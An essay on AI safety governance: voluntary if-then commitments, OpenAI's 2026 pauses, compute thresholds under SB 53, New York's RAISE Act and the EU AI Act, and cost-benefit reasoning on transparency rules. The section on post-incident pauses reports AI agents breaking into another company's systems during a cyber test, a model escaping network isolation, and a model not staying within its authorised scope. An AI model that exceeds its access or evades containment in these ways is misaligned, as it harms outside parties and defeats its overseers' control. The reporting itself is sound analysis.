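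### Commitments nobody wrote

Some critics would start the record earlier than 2025. They propose "retroactive if-then commitments", which would hold companies to what a sensible person would have committed to a few years ago. In 2020, such a person might have written that developers should pause if an AI system showed what looked like deception or pretended to share its developers' goals. The critics argue that models have since done this or come close to it, and that developers carried on. They conclude that developers should pause now, until safety researchers agree on what safeguards are needed and the companies have put them in place.

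The idea is a useful check on drifting standards, because people get used to behaviour that would have alarmed them earlier, and a company can't quietly change a commitment that only its critics hold. Karnofsky thinks a company would waste a pause if the evidence of danger were ambiguous, but the critics think a system that looks potentially dangerous is exactly the reason to pause, because anyone who waits for certainty will wait too long.

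Nobody agreed to these commitments, and critics who write the trigger today know which events have already happened. Real early triggers also turned out to be bad, at least in the view of the people who wrote them. In 2023 Anthropic made a model's ability to survive and replicate without human help one of its thresholds for stricter safeguards. Thirteen months later it demoted the threshold to a checkpoint that would prompt more testing, because it no longer thought that the ability, at the level it had first considered, called for ASL-3. I think this was more likely a bad guess in a new field than an early case of moving the goalposts, as a critic could call it. A commitment made in 2020 would have been a guess based on less information. The proposed pause would also be hard to end, since it would last until safety researchers agreed.

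### Pauses that followed incidents

Events prompted OpenAI's largest pauses in 2026 more than thresholds did. In July, during a test of their cyber abilities, some of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused runs in its research clusters that let frontier models execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

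It is hard to say how much the Critical threshold contributed to the slowdown. On 18 August OpenAI gave both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. On 1 September it wrote only that the two-week pause had come after the break-in. Astra was not involved in the break-in, and OpenAI had not designated any earlier model as Critical, so the model that caused it was below the level at which the framework called for a halt.

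The *Preparedness Framework* anticipated this kind of event quite accurately, warning in its entry for High cyber ability that a model able to act alone for long periods might get around sandboxing, the isolation meant to keep a model's actions inside a test environment. The failure was in coverage. OpenAI admitted that it had not been monitoring all of its training and test runs that used tools, and it believed that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If OpenAI finds that safeguards aren't working as expected, the framework commits it only to checking the information and reviewing the safeguards, so the pauses went well beyond what the framework required.

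A second stoppage came after 20 September, when a model in training got around its network isolation and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's later account.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for yet another reason. Reuters reported in September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. That finding concerned the model's behaviour, whereas the High and Critical levels describe what a model can do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed in November that the company had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Users had GPT-6.2 Astra by then, so the delay lasted weeks.

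People who want less regulation can point out that OpenAI stopped work at great expense when no law and, for the most part, no threshold required it, and that its reputation and customers' trust may have been incentive enough. People who want more can point out that it stopped after its agents had entered somebody else's computers, and that it alone decided when to start again. Both descriptions are fair, but neither gives much support to the if-then reply, in which safeguards are supposed to come before the harm.

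### Asking everyone to promise together

By November OpenAI had reached a conclusion close to Karnofsky's, that a company can't hold a hard line by itself. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on shared limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better prediction. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reported that GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91 on OpenAI's main test data, and that the company saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge below 0.8 and expected more between 0.68 and 0.7. Developers would promise not to go below an agreed figure until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a definite milestone.

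A number like this is harder to reinterpret than "significantly help", but Pachocki listed serious weaknesses. Developers use different test data, and a score does not correspond to any particular ability. Models can also become more capable by reasoning for longer, with no change in perplexity. No other developer had publicly agreed to the idea when he proposed it.

On 30 November OpenAI went further and called for developers to show adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies would not lose out commercially. The Ukrainian news report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (РБК-Україна, 2026) described the proposal, which is an if-then rule for the whole industry but still voluntary.

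### What a statute might change

The companies' own explanations are a fairly strong argument for putting triggers into law. Firstpost reported that Anthropic attributed the end of its pause commitment to "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. A rule that binds every developer would largely remove those reasons, at least within one country. Anthropic says as much in version 3.0, arguing that the best way to apply its recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether it is good enough.

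But the voluntary record also includes mistakes that a statute would have made harder to correct. If a legislature had copied Anthropic's 2023 threshold for replication, companies might have spent years under a trigger that Anthropic itself had abandoned. A regulator would also have faced the same inconclusive biology tests, and the power to fine companies for ignoring a threshold would not have helped it determine whether a model had crossed one.

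California has the nearest thing to a legal test so far. SB 53 holds large developers to the frameworks they publish, with penalties that could run into millions of dollars, so the Midas Project could present its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex as a breach of state law. As its founder, Tyler Johnston, described it, the law requires little: a company adopts a safety plan of its choice, changes it as needed, and must not violate it or lie about it. By that description, Anthropic's February 2026 revision would be lawful, because the company changed its policy openly before acting differently.

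Companies may also be able to choose which of their promises the law covers. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, and in May OpenAI (2026) published its own Frontier Governance Framework, which applies the relevant parts of the *Preparedness Framework* to legal requirements and leaves out internal practices that go beyond them. Companies have sensible reasons for this, since they will hesitate to write down an ambitious goal if missing it is illegal. But separate documents could leave the hardest commitments, such as halting at Critical, outside the enforceable one. No court has ruled on this. When Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

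## Do compute thresholds apply only if capabilities arrive?

People who make the if-then reply often treat compute thresholds as part of it. They point out that a law covering only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP exempts almost every company, and will apply to hardly anyone if AI stalls. They are partly right, because a compute threshold is a condition. But a developer meets it by using a certain amount of computation in training, so it measures spending rather than capability. A model can cross the threshold without being able to help anyone make a weapon, and a model that can help may fall below it.

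Legislators rely on compute because it has usually risen together with ability. Researchers have found that more compute, data and parameters give predictably better performance, a pattern they call a scaling law. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) treats scaling laws as the foundation of compute thresholds, which it describes as a simple but imprecise way to pick out models that deserve more attention. If the link between compute and ability weakens, the claim that these rules apply only once dangerous abilities arrive weakens too.

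### Where lawmakers drew the line

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Compute threshold | Money test | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | None | European Commission |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | 10^26 | None | Commerce Department |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | 10^26 | More than $100 million of training compute | A state agency, from 2027 |
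| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 | $500 million of yearly revenue, for the heavier duties | The legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 10^26 | The same | The legislature |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect from January 2027 | 10^26 | The same | The legislature |

In Europe, the legal test is still what a model can do. Article 51 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", and a model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them unless its developer shows otherwise. The Commission can also decide on other evidence that a model poses a systemic risk. The American laws define a frontier model as any general-purpose model above 10^26 FLOP, regardless of its capabilities.

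Under SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a model's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Anyone who has trained a model above the compute threshold, or has started to, must publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents. Heavier duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework, apply to developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same compute and revenue thresholds. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the signed Illinois act kept them.

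### Who is above it

Until 2025, the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP was a condition that no known model had met. At the end of December 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found around 20 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in Epoch's database, and no known model above 10^26. So in its first 14 months, Order 14110 had not required a report on any existing model because of its compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

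OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If that is right and GPT-4.5 took ten times as much, it took about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It probably exceeded the federal threshold, which had been revoked a few weeks earlier.

By then the states were writing their own laws. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. No official count exists yet, but New York will soon have one because its act requires the state to publish a list of the large developers that have filed statements. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), the registration portal opened on 10 November 2026 and companies have until 1 January 2027 to use it. National Law Review's *New York RAISE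 Act* explains that coverage depends on whether a developer builds, deploys or operates a model in the state, so the list may include foreign companies.

The thresholds cover only a few companies, which supports the defenders' point that the burden is narrow. But because they already cover some, a sceptic can no longer expect the rules to apply to no one if AI progress stalls.

### When compute and capability move together

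If compute and capability both keep rising, the threshold does roughly what its supporters want. The most capable models cross it, their developers know in advance that they will, and SB 53 covers a developer from the start of the training run. The duties therefore begin before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous, which is useful if the aim is to find out. But a large training run triggers them even if a dangerous ability appears years later or never.

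The claim that compute thresholds apply only if capabilities arrive holds if capabilities and training compute both stall before compute reaches the threshold. If training runs had stopped growing in 2024, no American developer would have reached 10^26 FLOP, and SB 53 would have applied to nobody.

If the stall began in December 2026 instead, the five to eight companies would stay covered, because SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who *has trained* a frontier model. They would still have to review their frameworks every year. Others would probably join them as chips got cheaper. A company that could not afford a 10^26 run in 2026 might manage one in 2030, even if the resulting model did nothing new. The revenue test would exempt smaller newcomers from the heavier duties, but the number of covered companies would still rise without any increase in danger.

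### When compute rises and capability stalls

Developers might also keep scaling up for little gain in capabilities. Investors would not fund this forever, but competition could sustain it for some years. Every new model would then cross the compute threshold, and the rule would apply though the models posed little risk.

Nothing quite like this has happened, though GPT-4.5 came closer than most models. It improved on GPT-4, but a compute threshold would have ranked it above a smaller Anthropic model that OpenAI reportedly considered better at coding, the skill most relevant to cyberattacks.

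*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that the most common complaint about SB 1047's trigger was that cheaper computing would carry ordinary models over 10^26 FLOP. Legislators responded by adding a $100 million cost test. A model had to exceed both figures, so the cost test could only narrow the law's coverage. Once a 10^26 FLOP run cost less than $100 million, the dollar figure would decide which models were covered, and the compute needed to reach it would rise as prices fell.

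That protects small developers if AI progress is slow, but it also makes the law more likely to miss a capable model that is cheap to train.

### When capability rises without the compute

Critics of SB 1047 soon pointed to OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model released in late 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, a smaller version that beat many frontier models at maths and coding. Within months o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 at both, and its training compute was probably also below the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

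GPT-5 is the best-known case. It was more capable than GPT-4.5 but, by Epoch's estimate, took less compute to train. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-5 exceeded 10^26 operations. If it didn't, and SB 53 had been in force, OpenAI would still have been a covered company because of GPT-4.5. But the law requires a release report only for models above the threshold, so OpenAI would have had to publish one for GPT-4.5 but not for the more capable GPT-5.

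A company that has never crossed the threshold is not covered at all. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that competed with leading American ones from earlier that year, and put the cost of its final training run at about $5.6 million. SB 1047's cost threshold was about 18 times that. The run would also have fallen below the compute threshold. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which could have done about 2 × 10^25 operations at their rated peak speed, a fifth of the threshold.

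Many people objected that the $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek V3 was misleading because it left out research, failed experiments and the price of the chips. Those omissions undermine the idea that anyone could copy DeepSeek for that sum, but they make little difference to the legal comparison, because SB 1047's cost threshold was also based on the compute used to train a particular model. The example is weaker because DeepSeek was catching up to American models that already had similar abilities. A rule aimed at the first appearance of a dangerous ability could have covered those models and still missed V3.

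### How quickly a threshold goes stale

Whether it matters that follower models fall below the compute threshold depends on the danger. Someone who mainly fears losing control of the newest models may be content to monitor only those. But capabilities that were new two years ago could still help a malicious novice make a biological weapon, especially in a model that anyone can download.

Suppose that a dangerous ability first appears in a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train, and that better methods divide the compute needed for the same ability by *r* each year. After *t* years a developer needs

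10^26 ÷ *r*^*t* FLOP.

If *r* is 3, close to what Epoch estimated for language models up to 2023, the ability takes about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP after two years, about a ninth of the American threshold and barely above the EU's. If *r* is 6, it takes about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold too. The EU's lower threshold therefore covers a given ability for longer, by about 25 months at the slower rate and 15 at the faster one, but not permanently.

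The formula is crude, because efficiency gains differ between tasks and nobody has measured them for bioweapons advice. Even so, California's legislators recognized the problem. They wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Defenders of compute thresholds who say they apply only once capabilities arrive should add that extending SB 53's threshold to these models would take another bill.

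### Moving the threshold

The obvious fix is to let regulators update the threshold. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. California's SB 1047 would have given this job to the state's Government Operations Agency from 2027.

SB 53 originally gave the Attorney General a similar power. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators removed this power to address opponents' concerns, and for the same reason raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold. The enacted law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. From 2028, New York's office will report on possible changes to its act. Illinois's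 agency will do so from 2029, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

A recommendation to change the threshold has no effect until legislators pass a bill. If the compute needed for an ability falls threefold a year, a legislature that shelves two annual reports leaves the threshold nine times too high. Letting an agency change the threshold is faster, but a company can reasonably object that the agency could then expand its own authority.

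It is also unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. California's department has to keep the definition of a frontier model fixed on models "at the frontier", which means raising the threshold as training runs grow. Keeping a particular dangerous ability within the law would mean lowering it as methods improve, so a single threshold can't do both. Raising it exempts companies that have fallen behind, which suits people who worry about the burden on small developers. But it also exempts the models that would worry someone who fears widespread access to last year's abilities.

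A May 2024 draft of SB 1047 was an attempt to avoid the dilemma. It covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. This would have tied the rule to a level of ability and let the compute threshold fall. But saturated benchmarks and leaked test questions would then have affected who had to obey the law. The final bill used the 10^26 figure without the benchmark comparison.

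California's criteria for future updates also favour numerical thresholds. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute meets the first criterion well but is hard for outsiders to verify, since companies rarely publish their totals and Epoch has to estimate them. National Law Review advises developers to record their "computing assumptions" in a memorandum, so in practice each company classifies itself first.

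Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that even a competent agency could keep compute useful as a proxy for capability. If capability comes increasingly from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning when a model is used, or new designs that AI systems help to find, an up-to-date compute threshold will still sort models badly.

### Counting what the threshold leaves out

Pistillo and Villalobos would keep compute thresholds but improve how compute is counted. They examine four ways to get more capability from less training compute and propose an adjustment for each.

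The fine-tuning loophole is the easiest to fix. A developer could train a model to just under the threshold, then continue training it and call that fine-tuning. One paper finds a significant gain, of about 2%, once fine-tuning reaches 14.4% of the original compute, and suggests counting fine-tuning toward the threshold when it exceeds 15%. The state laws count all of it.

In model expansion, a developer enlarges an existing model and continues training it, which saves 20 to 76% of the compute. SB 53's phrase "other material modifications" probably covers this too.

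Compute thresholds are harder to apply when one model is used to train another, usually through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten, so they would treat a distilled model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP as if it had taken up to 2 × 10^26. New York's original act also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 follows California's wording and has no such clause.

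The compute a model uses when answering is the hardest kind to count. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the most efficient amount can usually make up for about 100 times less training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then perform like one trained with 10^26. No compute threshold in the table counts this, and it is hard to see how one could, because customers may decide how long a model reasons. A threshold that counted it would apply to the same model on a high-compute setting but not on a low-compute one.

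These adjustments also depend on rough figures, because the estimates of savings come from experiments that weren't designed to measure them, as Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge. Each correction adds a definition to argue about, so the threshold would lose most of its simplicity, which was its great merit. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the compute it used to generate synthetic training data, or count a failed stretch of training twice when it restarts from a checkpoint. They expect companies to aim just below the threshold, and regulators to audit training runs to catch them.

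### Using compute as a first filter

Pistillo and Villalobos see the threshold as a way to pre-select models for closer scrutiny, including capability tests. Developers above the threshold would have to test their models, and the results would determine whether they also had to add safeguards. If compute rose while capabilities stalled, the rule would impose only an unnecessary round of testing. This is the most defensible version of the claim that compute thresholds apply only if capabilities arrive, because the more expensive duty, adding safeguards, would depend on what a model can do.

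The EU's rules depend only partly on a model's capabilities. Developers must evaluate models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but they must also manage systemic risks, track serious incidents and protect the models from theft, whatever the evaluation results. California's rules depend on capabilities even less. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he framed the debate as a choice between counting computations and evaluating a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold as SB 1047 and leaves the evaluation of risk mostly to developers' own frameworks.

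A compute threshold does not cover models trained with less compute. Lowering it would cover more of them. At the end of 2024, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP covered around 20 models, while one of 10^26 covered none. But if the compute needed for an ability keeps falling, it will eventually drop below any fixed threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a dangerous ability were the only trigger for regulation, developers would have a reason not to look for such abilities. A compute filter helps because it obliges developers to look, although a half-hearted test would still satisfy a loosely written rule.

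### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose entity-based regulation, which applies to companies based on their characteristics. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

Proponents of entity-based regulation, which supervises companies rather than individual models, compare AI with finance. A regulator can approve a drug once because it hardly changes after it leaves the factory, but a bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its internal processes fail, so financial regulators mostly supervise firms. AI developers constantly change their models and the systems around them, and some of the dangers don't belong to any one model. A developer might let a rival state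 steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. An entity-based rule also avoids arguments over when a modified model becomes a new one, since the company can report at regular intervals on everything it is building.

The state laws are hybrids in which a compute threshold determines which developers are covered, revenue determines how much they must do, and many of the duties concern the company as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested in July 2025, two months before SB 53 became law, that such a mix could be a sensible intermediate step.

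Revenue is a questionable entity test, however. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars and sells nothing can train a model above 10^26 FLOP and still escape the heavier duties. New York's original act would have covered it, because that act defined a large developer by whether it had spent $100 million in total on compute. The amended act replaced that test with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). But revenue is easier to check, because companies' accountants already report it, whereas research spending invites disputes over which salaries and experiments count.

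Companies could also try to split their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan seem right to reply that courts and regulators already have ways to deal with this in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and that an attempt would be easy to notice with so few firms at the frontier.

They are less confident about what to do if dangerous abilities spread to companies that spend far less than any sensible threshold. They think a rule for the largest developers would then still be necessary but not sufficient, and they admit they have no very good answer for the rest of the problem. Strict controls on possessing models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure from misuse. A company of DeepSeek's size in 2024 could fall outside their rule, as it fell outside SB 1047.

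A spending trigger is awkward for the if-then reply because it is even less tied to ability than a compute threshold is. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research would stay covered through a decade of disappointing models. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim otherwise. They want the law in place before clearly dangerous properties emerge because, for now, it would mainly help the government and the public learn what the risks are. That is an argument for accepting duties that apply whatever models can do, and its appeal to a sceptic depends on what those duties are. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range from disclosure to supervision as intensive as a nuclear plant's.

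## What do transparency rules cost if progress is slow, and are they still worth it?

Defenders of the transparency reply ask sceptics to accept disclosure, the lightest of the duties that apply whatever a model can do. Companies pay for it even if AI progress stalls, so the reply depends on how much disclosure costs and whether the information is still worth that much once the danger looks less likely.

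### What the rules require

The main transparency rules are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. The table shows their provisions for the largest developers.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it and review it every year | The same, but described "in detail" | Write one, and in some cases send it to the European AI Office |
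| New model | Publish a report that summarises the risk assessments | The same | Write a fuller report on how the model complies with the framework |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 2, 5 or 10 days, depending on the harm |
| Other duties | Run an anonymous channel for whistleblowers | Register every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
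| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | None in the Code itself |

The framework takes the most work. According to the text of SB 53 in AGORA, the framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets its capability thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally. A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. Companies must also send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

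The report on each new model is much lighter. Every frontier developer has to state details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and only the large ones have to add summaries of their risk assessments. A company that already publishes a system card can include all of this in the card.

New York's version adds a form of registration. Under the amended act published by the New York State Senate, large developers must file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. If the developer is a private company, the statement names anyone who owns 5% or more of it. A developer that doesn't file can owe $1,000 a day.

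The EU asks for more, and from more companies. According to a policy brief by interface, a European think tank, the Code's first tier covers nearly all providers of general-purpose models, who must document how they built them. The safety duties apply only to models that pose systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company that follows it complies with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects signatories to have less paperwork than companies that prove compliance in some other way, so the Code may well lower the cost of a law that would bind them anyway. The duties began in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), including the power to demand information, gain access to models or even recall them. Because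 a power of recall goes beyond transparency, a sceptic could accept SB 53 and still reject the European version.

Slow progress would affect some of these costs more than others. Companies would still maintain their frameworks, quarterly summaries, registration and whistleblower channels. The cost of reporting on new models depends on how often companies release them, and a company making only small improvements may still release something every few months. SB 53 requires a report for a "substantially modified" model as well as a new one.

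Incident reporting is the only requirement in the state laws that applies only after something dangerous happens. Both states define a critical safety incident narrowly. It must involve death or injury after someone steals a model's weights or the developer loses control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. If AI progress stalls and nothing goes wrong, a company may never file an incident report.

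### What compliance costs

The official figures cover the government's costs. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), written for California's senators shortly before the bill became law, reports that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mostly on eight staff. The department seems to have based this on an earlier version of the bill, under which it would have received the incident reports, a job the final law gives to the Office of Emergency Services. The analysis contains no estimate of developers' costs.

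*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, uses several leading language models to estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply with the RAISE Act. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is roughly $210,000 to $560,000 in the first year and $60,000 to $320,000 a year afterwards. The models read the act before New York amended it in 2026, and they had no information about how any particular company works.

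AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* calls ordinary estimates of the cost of AI laws "notoriously unreliable", which is some reason to try language models instead. The models' estimates for three bills were often similar to the official figures, though higher for continuing costs. This is weak support for the models' estimates, because the official figures are the kind of estimate the paper calls unreliable.

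The most detailed estimate comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which priced an early, strict draft of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, it assumed that five extra people would spend a little over five months on internal evaluations, at a cost of about €644,000. Outside evaluation would cost about €410,000, and documentation and quality management together would cost €360,000. The total is about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of the roughly €2 billion the company would need to invest.

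The Future Society, an advocacy group that wanted stricter rules, presented the figures as rough. Its percentage also makes the cost look small, because most of the €2 billion buys chips and other hardware that a company can use for many models. The same €1.4 million is nearly 3% of a year's staff and energy costs, which are about €50 million. The estimate is per model, so a company that released four such models in a year would pay about €5.7 million if none of the work carried over.

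The burden is heavier for smaller developers. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the compute, the estimated cost falls only to about €820,000, and its share of the investment rises from 0.07% to 1.34%. The American laws largely avoid this problem through their revenue test.

Other figures are less relevant. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* cites a German government estimate of about $600,000 upfront and $100,000 a year, but that is for a "high-risk" AI system, such as one a company might use for hiring, which falls under different rules. The Code of Practice gives no cost estimate, though it says that assessing and reducing systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources".

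None of these is a good estimate of what SB 53 or the RAISE Act costs a developer, but they suggest an order of magnitude. If New York's office costs as much to run as California's Department of Justice expected to spend, and five to eight companies split the bill equally, each would pay $250,000 to $400,000 a year. Adding the AEI figures for the first year gives roughly $460,000 to $960,000 per company, or about $3 million to $6.5 million for all of them. The real figure could be several times higher, because these sums leave out executives' time, outside lawyers and releases delayed to finish the paperwork.

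Part of that total isn't a cost of the law, because most of the companies already published safety frameworks and system cards before any law required it. The law adds only the cost of the extra work it requires, which nobody has estimated.

### The rule as insurance

The claim that transparency rules are worth their cost even if AI progress is probably slowing uses the same reasoning as insurance. A household pays a premium every year against a fire it doesn't expect, which is worthwhile if the premium is less than the chance of a fire multiplied by what the policy would save.

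For an AI rule, let *p* be the chance that the danger arrives, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of that loss that the rule would avert, *t* the triggered cost and *f* the fixed cost. If the danger arrives, the rule saves *rL* and costs *t* + *f*. If it doesn't, the rule saves nothing and costs *f*. On average the rule is therefore worth

*p*(*rL* − *t*) − *f*,

and it is worth having if *p*(*rL* − *t*) is greater than *f*. The break-even chance is *f* ÷ (*rL* − *t*).

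The numbers in this example are invented and cover all the regulated companies together for one year. Suppose the loss would be $100 billion and the rule would avert 1% of it, or $1 billion. The triggered cost is $200 million and the fixed cost is $5 million. The rule then breaks even when *p* is $5 million ÷ ($1 billion − $200 million), or 0.625%.

| Chance that the danger arrives | Expected cost | Expected loss averted | Net value |
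|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $13 million | $40 million | $27 million |
| 2% | $9 million | $20 million | $11 million |
| 0.625% | $6.25 million | $6.25 million | zero |
| 0.5% | $6 million | $5 million | −$1 million |

If a disappointing launch persuades an official that the danger is half as likely as before, *p* falls from 4% to 2%. The expected cost then falls from $13 million to $9 million, as defenders of conditional rules say it will, but the net value falls much further, from $27 million to $11 million. At 0.5%, the rule's expected cost is lower still, but it exceeds the expected benefit.

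A slowdown makes a rule both cheaper and less valuable, but people who defend these rules tend to mention only the lower cost. That doesn't show the rule is still worth it. The fixed cost also has to be small compared with what the rule could save. If the fixed cost in the example were $20 million, the break-even chance would be 2.5%, and the official who had just lowered their estimate from 4% to 2% would be right to drop the rule.

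In the original example, though, *p* would have to fall by a factor of more than six before the rule cost more than it was worth. That is far more than one launch could reasonably justify. Even Ryan Greenblatt's cut from 25% to 15% after GPT-5, which reflected most of a year of evidence, was much smaller. The same proportional cut would take *p* from 4% to 2.4%, and the rule would still be worth about $14 million a year.

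### The number nobody knows

People argue most about *p*, but the share of the loss that the rule would avert is at least as uncertain. A transparency rule doesn't stop anyone from doing anything dangerous, so it can help only if someone reads the disclosures and acts on them. An outside researcher might find a hole in a framework, an employee might report that the company is ignoring it, or a legislature that has seen several years of reports might write a better law. These are all plausible, but nobody has measured how often they would happen.

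By the formula, that chain must avert at least 0.45% of the loss for the rule to break even at a 2% chance of danger. If it averts only 0.1%, it saves $100 million, which is less than the triggered cost, so the rule isn't worth having at any value of *p*. Someone who thinks safety frameworks are public relations should therefore reject the rule even if they are sure the danger is coming.

The formula also overstates the value of rules with expensive triggers, because it assumes that nobody pays the triggered cost unless the danger is real. If *q* is the chance that a false alarm imposes that cost in a year when there is no danger, the rule's value falls by a further (1 − *p*)*qt*. At a 2% chance of danger, a false-alarm rate of about 5.6% is enough to cancel the whole $11 million. At a false-alarm rate of 30%, as in the earlier hypothetical test for biological weapons, the rule would have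 a net loss of nearly $48 million a year.

Transparency rules have an advantage over if-then rules because a false alarm usually means just an unnecessary report, so *t* is close to zero. Setting *t* to zero in the example lowers the break-even chance to 0.5% and makes false alarms almost harmless. Under the state laws, *t* is not quite zero because a company must follow its published framework. The framework may commit the company to expensive safeguards, although the company wrote it and can change it.

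The formula leaves out any benefit a transparency rule may have even if the danger never arrives. If that benefit is worth more than *f*, the rule is worth adopting at any value of *p*, including zero.

### Redundant after a plateau

*Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI, makes the fullest case for adopting light rules early. It proposes that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while they build the information, staff and legal authority to regulate well if they ever need to. Besides transparency and reporting rules, it calls for whistleblower protection, more government testing, better security for model weights and much more hiring of experts.

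They assume that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution, is a real possibility within ten years; that nobody knows what such systems will do or how best to manage them; that a technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight; and that building the capacity for that oversight takes years. They argue that the measures would impose "only negligible burdens" on AI companies, so the cost would fall mainly on taxpayers, and that governments should be willing to spend almost without limit. Even if a measure had a 95% chance of achieving nothing, they argue, a 5% chance that it helped would justify the money "a thousand times over".

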